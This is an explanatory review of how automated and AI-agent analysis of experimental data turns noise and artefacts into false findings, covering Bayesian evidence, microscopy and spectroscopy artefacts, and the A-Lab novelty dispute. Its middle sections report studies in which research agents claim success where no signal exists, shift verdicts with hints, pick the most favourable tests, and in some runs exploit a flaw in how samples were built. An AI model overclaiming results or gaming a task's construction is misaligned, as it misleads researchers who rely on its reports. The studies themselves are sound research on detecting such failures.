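The difference between a ratio of 45 and a ratio of 2.7 matters a great deal when real features are rare. If the odds against a candidate start at 19 to 1, as in the example with 200 features, the claim has a 70% chance of being true with a ratio of 45 but only a 12% chance with a ratio of 2.7.

Better presentation cannot strengthen the evidence for a finding. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory by which no processing after the measurement can add information about the target. A sharper rendering or a more fluent explanation can at best preserve what the instrument recorded. A language model also brings outside knowledge from papers, which can reasonably change how plausible a claim was at the start but does not make the image stronger evidence. The same limit applies to a second model that grades the first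 one's output on its appearance alone.

The choice of test can greatly change the strength of the evidence. Kamitani and Shirakawa give the example of reconstructing what a person saw from their brain activity. An image generator produces realistic pictures whether or not the brain signal contributes much, so a genuine reconstruction might look realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time. A realistic picture would then be only 1.06 times as likely if the reconstruction were genuine. If the test is instead to pick the right original from 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, so success would be 90 times as likely if the reconstruction were genuine. By analogy, a plausible paragraph about line defects is weak evidence that an agent can see them. Picking out the one image with a line defect from 100 similar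 images would be much better evidence.

Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference. They also say that the effective number of analyses has no unique value unless every analysis the agent could have tried can be listed, so their formula shows where an overestimate comes from but can't be used to calculate its exact size. The 50 and the 20 are not measurements of any microscopy agent. Measuring the real rate would require running the whole pipeline on negative controls, which are data known to lack the feature.

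### Research agents with nothing to find

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured that rate for a different task, forecasting financial returns. The data were simulated, so the right answer was known. Each agent received 700 months of returns and eight anonymous series that might predict them, and could use up to 40 calls to run code and try models. It then had to state whether its model would forecast later returns better than their historical average did. The instructions asked for a model that would beat the average, but allowed the agent to conclude that none could.

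In 110 of the samples, nothing predicted the returns. Opus 5.5 reported a successful model in 34% of them, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44% and the open model Qwen3-32B in 35%. A conventional regression test, corrected for the number of predictors tested, gave a false positive in 8% of the same samples.

The samples were somewhat harder than usual. At least one useless predictor looked significant before correction in 51% of the 80 samples in the main group, compared with a usual rate of 39%, estimated from a larger simulation. Eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 34% of the time. An agent that tries every predictor and accepts the best one will therefore often be wrong, even without an elaborate search.

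When one of the eight series did weakly predict returns, explaining 1% of their variation, Opus and Terra detected it more often than the conventional test. But a test also detects more if it accepts weaker evidence. After Liu loosened the conventional test to match each agent's false-positive rate, none of the three commercial agents clearly beat it, and Qwen did worse.

Liu then added a one-sentence instruction that the agent should claim success only if it would reject "no out-of-sample predictability at the 5% significance level", taking account of every model it had evaluated. Liu reran Sol and Terra without this instruction for a fair comparison, so their figures differ slightly from those above.

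| Agent | False positives, without the sentence | With it | Detections, without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

False positives nearly vanished, so the agents could have applied a stricter standard all along. The share of real predictors they detected varied widely. Opus detected 45%, while an equally strict conventional test would have detected about 39%. Sol and Terra became far too cautious, detecting 6% and 15%, while a conventional test with a 1% false-positive rate would have detected about 25%.

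Opus claimed success 74% of the time when a predictor existed and 34% of the time when none did, so Kamitani and Shirakawa's ratio was about 2. With the extra sentence, the ratio was roughly 15, but this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three false positives.

A hint about what to expect also changed the verdicts. In a separate set of samples, some with a real signal and some without, Opus claimed success 32% of the time when told that forecasting was very unlikely to work, 46% with no hint, and 61% when told that earlier research had found a genuine signal. Sol's and Terra's verdicts shifted in the same direction. Some of Terra's models exploited a flaw in how Liu had built these samples, but the effect was still large after accounting for that. A microscopy agent receives similar hints when it is given the name of the material and told to find interesting features.

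None of these data came from a laboratory. The predictors were anonymous columns of numbers, whereas a microscopy agent has a lot of information about its material and works with images in which neighbouring pixels often share the same errors. Liu warns that the results do not establish error rates for agents in other fields. The results support the claim that an agent's threshold for reporting a finding depends on its instructions, but they are weaker evidence of what that threshold will be in microscopy.

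### Why agents seldom report that nothing is there

Bao and colleagues found a related tendency in AI models, which seldom propose null hypotheses (explicit claims that two things are unrelated or do not differ). Scientists also seldom proposed them, but all 26 AI systems in the study proposed them even less often, including "deep research" agents that could search the web. The finding relies on a classifier trained to recognise null hypotheses, not on the scientists' ratings. Because it concerns hypotheses proposed before a model has seen any results, it does not establish that a model will misjudge data that show nothing.

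The likely cause is the models' training text, since researchers publish positive results much more readily than null ones. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, add that papers also leave out the practical knowledge that helps an experienced researcher distrust a curve with the wrong shape or a result that looks too clean. They argue that more of the same text will not supply this knowledge, and cite Raccuglia and colleagues (2016), whose machine-learning model learned from unpublished failed syntheses and beat experienced chemists at predicting which conditions would produce certain new crystals. Their argument that knowledge is missing is more persuasive than their claim that the problem can't be fixed, since laboratories could record their failures and artefacts.

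The bias in the literature also weakens the novelty check. If several groups looked for a defect and found nothing, they may never have published their results. The agent's literature search then finds no earlier work on the defect, and the agent scores its claim as new.

Agents can answer no when the question allows it. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent based on GPT-5.2-Codex, an older model, yes-or-no questions about 11 real datasets. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers repeated each analysis 100 times with small changes that should not have mattered, and also ran the agent on copies of the data that they had shuffled to remove any real relationship. A yes was poorly supported for six datasets, but for five of them the agent's average answer was already on the "no"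 side. The average was misleading only for the sixth, where it leaned slightly towards yes, at 55.8, although the agent's answers overlapped too much with its answers on shuffled data to support a yes.

A single run could still reach the wrong conclusion, and Rewolinski and colleagues found that the agent's stated confidence poorly predicted whether its conclusion would hold up in other runs. They also saw the agent over-interpret non-significant estimates and rely on whichever test was most favourable.

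The wording of the request seems to explain much of the difference between these experiments. Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding and got false positives at least 54% of the time. Liu's instructions allowed the answer "none", and false positive rates were 16% to 44%, or 0% to 3% when the instructions included an explicit standard of evidence. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but within Liu's experiment only the instructions changed. Asking for interesting features in a micrograph is most like asking for a compelling finding, because both imply that there is something to find.

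### When it makes sense to flag too much

However, a system that looks for unexpected discoveries is a screening tool, and it should flag too much as long as the flagged features are easy to check. In the example with 200 candidates, 54% of the 17.5 flagged features are false, but a researcher who follows up all of them confirms 8 real ones, which takes about two checks for each real feature. Checking all 200 candidates would take 20 checks for each real feature.

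How far this argument holds depends on how much time and effort one more check takes. Suppose a looser threshold raised the power to 0.95 and the false-alarm rate to 0.20. The agent would flag 9.5 real features and 38 false ones. That means 30 more checks for 1.5 more real features, or 20 checks for each additional real feature. This is well worth doing if a check is a quick second scan of the same spot, but probably not if it is a day at a synchrotron. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that an output with almost no value as evidence can still be very useful as a source of ideas, as long as nobody reports it as a confirmed result.

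Yongtao Liu, a materials scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee (not the author of the forecasting experiment), has used this kind of screening on halide perovskites, which are materials for solar cells. *Accelerating Structure-Property Relationship Discovery with Multimodal Machine Learning and Self-Driving Microscopy* (Gong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, describes one such experiment. A conductive atomic force microscope touched a perovskite film with a fine tip and measured how the current changed with voltage. After 10 starting points, an algorithm chose 200 more, favouring places where it predicted an unusual curve or where the surface looked different from those already measured. Novelty here means difference from the other measurements in the same experiment, and the algorithm did not consult the literature.

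The search found differences in hysteresis, where the current at a given voltage depends on earlier voltages. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI helps Yongtao Liu build self-driving lab experiments* reports that the hysteresis loop opened at different voltages depending on the local arrangement of crystal grains. Gong and colleagues found that the voltage conditions for hysteresis were different at the junctions between grain boundaries than elsewhere, and human experts then interpreted the patterns. A person choosing measurement points by hand could easily have missed them. Random noise would not be expected to follow the grains, which suggests a real effect. But an artefact could also follow them, because the contact area between tip and surface changes where grains meet.

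"The most common false novelty is measurement noise, or experimental artifacts," Yongtao Liu told the laboratory. A faulty measurement is almost by definition unlike its neighbours, so an algorithm that selects unusual curves will also select faulty ones. Liu has developed a partial remedy, a gate that trains the model only on data that fit its assumptions. If the analysis assumes one peak and a curve has two, the system sets the curve aside for separate review, which may show that it is a fault or a discovery.

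A follow-up measurement can expose a false finding only if it doesn't repeat the error that produced the finding. Suppose the researcher repeats the measurement on all 17.5 flagged features, again with a power of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If all the false findings came from random noise, 6.4 real features and about 0.5 false ones would pass, so only 7% of the surviving findings would be false. But if half of the false findings were artefacts that appear every time the instrument scans the sample in the same way, about 5 false ones would pass, and 44% of the surviving findings would be false.

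## How noise and artefacts become findings in images, spectra and diffraction patterns

Human analysts and earlier software were already making nearly all of the errors that turn noise and artefacts into findings before language models existed. These errors matter for analysis agents because agents work from the same data and call the same filters, detectors and fitting routines, often without anyone looking at the intermediate steps.

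### Dim columns in a noisy image

An agent that looks for missing sulfur atoms in MoS₂ needs a rule for how dim a column has to be. Suppose it flags any column more than three standard deviations below the average brightness. If the noise follows a bell curve, a complete column falls that low with a probability of about 0.00135. An image of 10,000 complete sulfur columns therefore gives, on average,

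$$10{,}000 \times 0.00135 \approx 13.5$$

false vacancies. The agent sees a dozen or so dim spots scattered over a regular lattice, which is what a slightly defective crystal looks like. It may go on to report a density. MoS₂ has about 1.16 × 10¹⁵ sulfur columns per square centimetre, so the false vacancies work out at about 1.6 × 10¹² per square centimetre. That is a believable figure, roughly a sixth of the density that Qiu and colleagues reported for real samples.

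More noise does not increase the number of false vacancies, because the threshold moves with the noise, but it hides the real ones. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 columns have lost an atom and are half as bright as the rest:

| Noise (standard deviation as a share of normal brightness) | Real vacancies flagged | False vacancies flagged | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 13 | 22% |
| 17% | 24 | 13 | 36% |
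| 25% | 8 | 13 | 63% |

The agent can check for false vacancies by counting the unusually bright columns in the same image. Noise should also put about 13.5 complete columns more than three standard deviations above the average brightness. Few defects make a sulfur column brighter, so if the image has about as many bright outliers as dim ones, most of the dim ones are probably noise. A threshold of four standard deviations would leave only about 0.3 false vacancies, but the agent would miss more real ones. A second scan would remove nearly all the false vacancies, but it exposes the crystal to the beam again, and the beam can create vacancies.

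### Contrast that changes with thickness and tilt

A column can also change brightness with no change in its atoms. In *A recursive self-improvement framework for electron microscopy analysis*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out that local contrast can vary strongly, or even reverse, with the specimen's composition, orientation and thickness.

Contrast reversal is mainly a problem in conventional high-resolution transmission microscopy, where a broad beam passes through the specimen and interference between electron waves forms the image. A thicker specimen shifts the scattered waves relative to the unscattered ones, which can turn dark atomic columns bright. Many specimens taper towards an edge, so a single image may show dark atoms on one side and bright atoms on the other. An agent could mistake these for two phases and report a boundary between them. Changing the focus would expose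 the mistake, because a boundary caused by interference, unlike a real one, moves or disappears. Simulating images of one structure at several thicknesses is another good test.

HAADF images are much less prone to contrast reversal. But thicker columns still look brighter, and a slight tilt usually dims a column, so a surface step or a bent region can be mistaken for a change in composition.

### Distortions from the scanner and the tip

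Scanning probe images have errors in shape as well as brightness. *How scanning probe microscopy can be supported by Artificial Intelligence* (Pregowska, Roszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes how slow scans leave time for thermal drift, which makes distances in the image unreliable. Suppose an image covers 50 nanometres and the sample drifts by 1 nanometre along the slow scan direction before the scan ends. Every distance in that direction is wrong by about 2%. The agent measures a stretched lattice and reports strain, which is common in thin films. If the sample instead drifts sideways by the same amount, the rows lean by about one degree and a square lattice looks skewed.

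The scanner itself can also distort the image. It moves the tip with a ceramic that changes length under a voltage, and the ceramic keeps creeping for a while after the voltage settles. The distortion is worst at the start of a scan, so the agent might report strain that decreases with distance from one edge of the image. A second scan of the same area would show less of it. For steady drift, the better test is to rotate the scan direction by 90 degrees, because real strain rotates with the crystal in the image and distortion from drift does not.

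Pregowska and colleagues also list blunt, damaged and dirty tips. A tip with a rounded end touches a small particle before it is directly above it and loses contact only well past it. For a tip of radius $R$ and a spherical particle of radius $r$ on a flat surface, the apparent width is

$$w = 4\sqrt{Rr}$$

A particle 2 nanometres across looks about 13 nanometres wide under a scanning probe tip with a 10-nanometre radius, although its height is still correct. An agent that segments the image will find flat discs of very similar size and may report that the synthesis produced uniform platelets. If the tip has an irregular shape, every particle appears to have that shape and face the same way. Imaging a test sample with known dimensions shows how the tip affects the image.

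### Filters that turn noise into a lattice

Microscopists often clean up atomic images with a Fourier filter. A Fourier transform breaks the image into waves, and a crystal concentrates its signal in a few of them, which show up as bright spots. The software keeps those spots, discards the rest and transforms the result back into an image.

Noise contains every spatial frequency, including those the filter keeps. A filtered image of a disordered film therefore shows patches of lattice with the spacing that the filter selected, and dislocations seem to appear where the patches don't line up. An agent could mistake the patches for nanocrystals, or the apparent dislocations for defects in a real crystal. It can catch the error by running the same filter on random numbers, or by looking for the feature in the unfiltered image, as Qiu and colleagues did.

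The same assumption of regularity can hide real defects, because a single missing atom spreads its signal across all the waves and the filter removes most of it. Yang and colleagues had two experts review 154 cases that software based on periodicity and symmetry had already analysed. In 21 of them, the experts marked features where the software had found nothing.

### Einstein from noise

Averaging many images normally reduces noise, but it can also produce a clear picture of something that isn't in any of them. The best-known example comes from cryo-electron microscopy, which determines the shape of a protein from thousands of very noisy images of frozen copies. Each copy sits in a different position, so the software aligns every image to a template before averaging.

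Aligning images to a template before averaging them can make the template appear in the average, even when the images contain only noise and the average should be flat. For each image, the alignment step picks the position in which the random speckle looks most like the template, and the average keeps that resemblance. If the template is a photograph of Albert Einstein, averaging images of pure noise produces a recognisable picture of him.

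A rough calculation shows how strong the effect is. Let the template have $N$ pixels, let there be $M$ noise images, and let $m$ be the average of the best match among all the alignments, in standard deviations. The correlation between the averaged image and the template is then about

$$\rho \approx \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + N/M}}$$

With 1,000 independent alignments, $m$ is about 3.24. For a template of 64 by 64 pixels, a single aligned image then correlates with the template at only 0.05, which is too weak to notice. The average of 1,000 images correlates at 0.85, and the average of 10,000 at 0.98. These figures are approximate because real alignments overlap and are not independent, but the result does look more like Einstein as more noise images are averaged.

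In 2013 Richard Henderson, a structural biologist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on cryo-electron microscopy, used the example as a warning in response to a published structure of the HIV envelope protein. He and other critics argued that its images might contain little except noise, which the team that published the structure disputed. Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory have since proved that the phases of the averaged image, which determine where its edges and features fall, converge on those of the template, with an error inversely proportional to the number of noise images.

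These were human analysts using alignment software, but an agent that collects examples of a defect and averages them can make the same mistake. The 13.5 false vacancies above are each at least three standard deviations too dim, while their neighbours are dim or bright at random. If the agent averages 13 small crops centred on the false vacancies, the neighbours average to roughly normal brightness while the centre stays dark, so the result looks like a clean, isolated vacancy. Its depth would be suspicious, because with 10% noise the average false vacancy is about 33% dimmer than a normal column, whereas a real one should be about 50% dimmer.

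In cryo-electron microscopy, a simple test is to align the same images to a different template. Noise will take on the new template's shape, while a real protein should keep its own. The equivalent test for the vacancies is to pick the columns from one scan and average the same positions in another. The dark spot disappears if noise produced it.

### Detectors outside their training data

A neural network that finds atoms or defects learns what they look like from its training images. Images of a new material may differ in spacing, brightness and noise, but the network will still return a list of coordinates. The agent receives these as measurements, with no indication that they are guesses.

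Yang and colleagues tested how well such detectors transfer to a new material. They trained networks on 151 microscopy cases that did not include tungsten diselenide, then ran them on 107 images of that material. They scored the results with F1, which falls when a detector reports defects that aren't there and when it misses real ones. A standard network called U-Net scored 27%. Their own smaller network, which learned from both experts' labels and methods based on crystal physics, scored 64%. When they trained the same small network on the labels alone, it scored less than 4%.

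Readers can't tell from the low scores how many of the errors were false findings, because F1 combines them with misses. Part of the problem is that experts label only some of the defects in an image, and a network trained in the usual way learns to treat the rest as background.

An agent can check its analysis with little extra effort by comparing the results of two detectors that work differently. Yang and colleagues' system compares its neural network with physics-based methods and treats disagreement as one sign that an analysis may be failing. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network learned partly from the output of those same methods. Simulated images of the new material, with defects at known positions, would be a more independent test.

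### Extra peaks and leftover background in spectra

Adding a peak to a fitted curve can't make the best fit worse, because the fitting routine could set the new peak's height to zero. R² therefore tends to rise with the number of peaks, so a threshold such as SciLink's 0.95 can reject a fit with too few peaks but not one with too many.

The usual safeguard is to charge a penalty for each peak. A peak has three adjustable numbers (position, height and width). Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common penalty, an extra peak in a spectrum of 500 points must reduce the misfit by at least

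$$3 \times \ln 500 \approx 18.6$$

where the misfit is the sum of squared errors in units of the noise. This would stop most attempts to fit peaks to noise. It doesn't help when the shape in the data is real and the model of a peak is wrong. In X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, which measures the energies of electrons that X-rays knock out of a surface, many metals give a peak with a tail on one side. A symmetrical peak can't cover the tail, so the routine adds a small second peak. The agent sees a main peak and a shoulder and may report that part of the metal has oxidised. Measuring a clean piece of the metal on the same instrument would show the tail there too.

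An agent can also mistake one phase for two in X-ray diffraction. An ordinary copper X-ray tube emits two wavelengths that differ by about 0.25%, so every peak is a close pair. Near 20 degrees the two are about 0.05 degrees apart and merge, but near 100 degrees the gap is about 0.34 degrees. An agent that fits one of these high-angle pairs in isolation could report two phases with slightly different spacings. The two wavelengths determine exactly how the gap grows with angle, and the second peak is always about half as strong as the first.

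Many spectra also have a large background, and errors in subtracting it can look like a signal. In electron energy-loss spectroscopy, the background falls steeply with energy. The software fits a curve of the form $AE^{-r}$ just before the energy at which an element's signal should begin, extends the curve and subtracts it. Oxygen's signal begins at about 532 electronvolts (eV). Suppose the fit is centred on 480 eV, the agent looks for oxygen at 560 eV, and the fitted exponent is 3.05 when the true value is 3. The fitted curve then falls slightly too fast and leaves

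$$1 - \left(\frac{560}{480}\right)^{-0.05} \approx 0.8\%$$

of the background behind as apparent oxygen.

If the background at that point is 100,000 counts, the leftover is about 770 counts and the random noise about 316, so a cautious agent might ignore the leftover. With ten times as many counts, the leftover is 7,700 and the noise only 1,000, which puts the false oxygen signal nearly eight standard deviations above zero. Because more data make this error look more significant, high statistical significance doesn't rule it out. The agent should instead fit the background over several energy ranges and check whether the oxygen signal changes. A genuine oxygen signal also rises abruptly at its starting energy, while an error in the background builds up gradually.

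This matters for the vacancy question because spectroscopy is one way to tell an oxygen atom from a missing sulfur atom. A poor subtraction could create a false oxygen signal at every site, or remove the signal where oxygen is present.

### One moving peak, two phases

Spectral unmixing can produce extra components, much as peak fitting can produce extra peaks, because the method returns as many components as the analyst or agent specifies.

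A film with only one phase can have a single emission peak whose energy shifts smoothly from one side of the film to the other, perhaps because one side is more strained. Unmixing adds fixed component spectra together in varying amounts and cannot slide a component along the energy axis, so it fits the shifting peak with two overlapping peaks, one at slightly lower energy and one at slightly higher energy. As the real peak moves to higher energy, the amount of the first component falls and the amount of the second rises.

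A shifting peak can closely imitate a mixture of two phases. If the peak is bell-shaped and its total shift equals its standard deviation, one component reproduces about 96% of the signal, measured by the sum of squares, and two reproduce more than 99%. The agent gets two clean spectra, two complementary maps and a small error, and it reports two phases with a gradual transition between them. With a third component, it could also report an intermediate phase.

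A few raw spectra may not be enough to tell whether the film has one phase or two, because two overlapping peaks also look like one shifting peak when their relative heights change. Peak width is a better guide. If the film held two phases with peaks one standard deviation apart, the combined peak from an equal mixture would be about 12% wider than the peak from either phase alone, whereas a single shifting peak would keep the same width. An agent could therefore fit one peak at every point and map its position and width before trying any unmixing. This doesn't prove that the film is a single phase, but it provides a single-peak explanation that the two-phase claim has to improve on.

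An algorithm that chooses where to measure next can make such errors worse by collecting more bad data. In *Quality-Controlled Active Learning via Gaussian Processes for Robust Structure–Property Learning*, Chowdhury, Narasimha and colleagues (2026) found that a standard algorithm of this kind kept sampling a noisy region. They prevented this with a quality gate.

### The A-Lab claim and the software behind it

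The most prominent dispute over automated analysis of materials data concerns X-ray diffraction at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that mixes powders, heats them and measures the products. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 "novel compounds" from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. As far as the researchers knew, 52 of the 58 targets had no previously reported synthesis. The researchers obtained two more compounds by regrinding or reheating samples themselves, for a total of 43.

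A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at particular angles, which depend on the distances between its layers of atoms. The heights of the peaks depend on which atoms are in the layers. To test whether a powder contains a given structure, crystallographers use Rietveld refinement. They calculate the whole pattern that the structure should produce, then adjust details such as the spacing and the particle size until it matches the measurement as closely as possible. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

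$$R_{wp} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{obs}} - y_i^{\text{calc}})^2}{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{obs}})^2}}$$

where $y_i^{\text{obs}}$ and $y_i^{\text{calc}}$ are the measured and calculated intensities at each angle and $w_i$ is a weight. A lower value means a closer fit.

A-Lab did this in two automated steps. First, a neural network identified the phases in the powder. The researchers trained a separate copy for each target on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds with the same elements. They had no earlier experimental reports of the targets, so they calculated the targets' patterns from predicted structures. They then ran one hundred versions of the network, each with random parts removed, and used the share that agreed as the confidence.

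In the second step, another program carried out an automated refinement. Szymanski and colleagues had trained it by trial and error on eight diffraction patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. They rewarded it for reducing $R_{wp}$ and penalised it for crashes and wasted steps. In a test on three mixtures of two other compounds, it recovered roughly the right proportions. The reward depended on how well the chosen phases fitted, and the program could not replace them with others.

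Neither step used a language model. Models trained on text suggested recipes but were not used to analyse the diffraction patterns. The researchers refined patterns by hand when the automated fit was poor.

### The 2024 critique

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised A-Lab's diffraction fits on the social network X soon after publication. He described some of the models as "utterly, completely different" from the data (VentureBeat, *AI meets materials science*). He then went through all 43 compounds with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

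Their main objection concerns how the atoms are arranged. When a crystal contains two similar metals, they can occupy fixed, alternating positions (an ordered structure) or share the same positions at random (a disordered one). Ordering usually lowers the symmetry and adds peaks to the diffraction pattern or changes the heights of existing ones. Many of the real compounds are disordered, but the Materials Project, the database of calculated structures from which A-Lab took its targets, contains only ordered versions because standard calculations can't place a fraction of an atom at a site.

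A-Lab's researchers selected targets that the database marked as "theoretical", meaning they were not in the main catalogue of experimentally known crystals. They also excluded compositions that appeared in a handbook and in a dataset extracted from more than 24,000 papers. An ordered version of a known disordered compound could still pass these checks as new. A novelty score based on a literature search has the same weakness.

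A-Lab's researchers classed 36 of 43 compounds as full successes. In the other seven, the target made up less than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues counted four kinds of error among the 36. They found at least one error in 35 of these compounds, and more than one in some.

| Error | Compounds affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support a conclusion | 18 | KMn₃O₆ |
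| The refinement used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| There is no evidence for the predicted ordering, and a disordered version is known | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
| The identification is correct, but the compound was already known | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ |

Mg₃NiO₄ was one of the two compounds that needed human help. Its predicted structure has magnesium and nickel in fixed positions and should give an extra peak near 21 degrees. The measured pattern lacks that peak and matches a long-known series of mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, in which the two metals share positions at random. The spacing of the atoms in these mixtures changes steadily with composition, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab sample measured 4.203, which corresponds to about 26% nickel, close to the 25% that the formula Mg₃NiO₄ requires.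 The powder therefore had the right composition but not the predicted structure.

In Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, the evidence was the height of a peak near 18.4 degrees. This peak should be 33% as high as the strongest one if the structure is disordered, and 59% as high if it has the predicted ordering. A-Lab's model greatly overestimated the measured height. The model also barely accounted for a peak just above 30 degrees, which Leeman and colleagues thought most likely came from another known compound, with the spinel structure.

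Sometimes X-ray diffraction can't show whether a structure is ordered or disordered. X-rays scatter from electrons, and tin and antimony atoms have almost the same number of them, so the ordered and disordered forms of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ give nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues fitted the data successfully with a disordered compound known since the 1980s plus some tin oxide. The data are about equally likely under either structure, and the known compound is the simpler explanation.

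For KMn₃O₆, the critique relied partly on chemical knowledge that the diffraction pattern doesn't provide. Leeman and colleagues noted that potassium permanganate forms a known compound, K₀.₃MnO₂, when it decomposes above 800°C, and A-Lab had heated its sample to 1,000°C. The known compound's pattern reproduced the main peaks, though not all of their heights.

For their reanalysis, Leeman and colleagues recovered the data by digitising published plots and did not have the instrument settings, so they did not present their fits as definitive. These limits weaken any single alternative identification more than the general criticism, because an absent peak is still absent in a digitised plot, and the original analysis needed to exclude the known compounds. Leeman and colleagues called the original approach a positive testing strategy, one that looks only for evidence in favour of the hypothesis.

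### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he added data that he argued confirmed A-Lab had made the compounds. VentureBeat quotes him as conceding that "a human can perform a higher-quality" refinement. When the critics posted a preprint of their analysis in January 2024, Ceder objected that it had not been peer reviewed and said he believed it contained multiple errors. *PRX Energy* published the analysis that March.

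The formal correction did not appear until 2026, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they meant "novel" to describe materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the result. They removed one of the 41 compounds, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40, they upheld 36 and judged four inconclusive. The title now ends in "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", and the reported success rate has dropped from 71% to 63%.

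These 36 are not the same set as the 36 in the critique, and the two results conflict less than they seem to. The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), counts a synthesis as a success if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. Mg₃NiO₄ with its metals mixed at random can therefore be a success for A-Lab and still be a known material whose predicted structure was wrong. The article also acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets.

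As for the poor fits, the correction reports that the pattern for each of the 36 upheld compounds fits satisfactorily only with the target included. This is a much better test than a low $R_{wp}$ because it compares the fits with and without the claimed phase. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) applies a similar test to its own compound, Y₂MnFeO₆, where adding the target accounted for several otherwise unexplained peaks. But if a disordered structure can count as the target, passing the test shows that the powder contains that family of structures, not that the atoms are ordered.

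Later work supports the critics' argument about disorder. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) describes a program that searches for known disordered parents of predicted ordered crystals. Of 35 phases that A-Lab reported as successes, 22 have a disordered parent in the experimental literature. For 16 of these, the program found the same parent as Leeman and colleagues. The 22 include some that only the critics' manual search had found, so the count is not fully independent of their work. The program also found parents for three compounds where the critics had suspected one but not identified it.

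The evidence suggests that A-Lab's software was fairly good at recognising that a powder contained roughly the intended structure, but poor at telling ordered from disordered versions. The researchers relied on databases that could not show this difference when they claimed novelty. The episode as a whole was not an AI hallucination, because the program that lowered $R_{wp}$ did what it had learned to do, and the researchers wrote the title and made the claim of novelty themselves.

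The same confusion has continued elsewhere. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) reports that a generative model proposed a compound, TaCr₂O₆, whose disordered form chemists had made in 1971. In another project, researchers made 7 of 16 predicted compounds, six of which had apparently been reported before. The article also describes attempts to make 34 predicted compounds that suited a quick melting method. Three formed the predicted ordered structure and had not been reported before.

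A-Lab now checks its results more. For *The Precursor Genome*, a 2026 dataset of 1,351 diffraction scans from the lab, human experts reviewed the automated refinements and redid the ones they judged wrong. Recatala Gomez (2026) reports in a conference abstract that the lab also uses energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy, which measures how much of each element a sample contains. This would help catch a product with the wrong composition, but it could not have distinguished the ordered form of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ from the disordered form, because both contain the same elements in the same proportions.

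## How often agents misread experimental data

Most tests of analysis agents combine false findings and missed features in a single score, so they don't measure how often an agent over-interprets data.

### A test in which every error was an omission

In *Agentic-J*, Johanns, Moor and colleagues (2026) counted the two errors separately for one dataset. Their system, Agentic-J, runs the image-analysis program Fiji from plain-language instructions. The images came from a published study of *Leishmania major*, a parasite that lives inside host cells, and the question was whether the parasite's growth is linked to its host cell's death. The agent had to align a film of the living cells with an image of the same cells after staining, pick out the nuclei with the stain that marks dying cells, and match each parasite to a nucleus.

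The agent agreed with the experts on 88.89% of 45 parasites. Its specificity (the share of parasites in healthy cells that it classified correctly) was 100%, and its sensitivity (the same share for dying cells) was 50%. These percentages imply that the agent missed five of the 10 parasites in dying cells and made no false claims of cell death for the other 35. Johanns and colleagues trace the misses to parasites that the agent couldn't match to a nearby nucleus. The agent documented this problem itself and suggested its distance limit might be too strict.

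The perfect specificity is weaker evidence than it sounds. With no false positives in 35 cases, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 8%. The agent also started from experts' hand-drawn outlines of the parasites, so it could not report a parasite that wasn't there, and a user checked its alignment of the two recordings.

### Running the instrument and reading the data

Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, tested agents on whole physics experiments. Their benchmark, Q-DevBench, has 37 tasks based on real measurements, and 17 of the tasks involve scanning probe images. The agent operates a virtual instrument, a program that returns recorded values when the agent sets a voltage or scans an area, and then analyses the data. In one task, the agent scans a chromium oxide surface, counts the flat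 terraces and measures the height of the steps between them. The expected answer is nine terraces, with steps of about 0.454 nanometres.

Ten combinations of model and software attempted every task five times, for 1,850 runs, and a language model graded each run against a rubric. The agents met 70–83% of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28–46% of those for analysis. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest analysis score and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Giving OpenAI's models more reasoning effort made no reliable difference.

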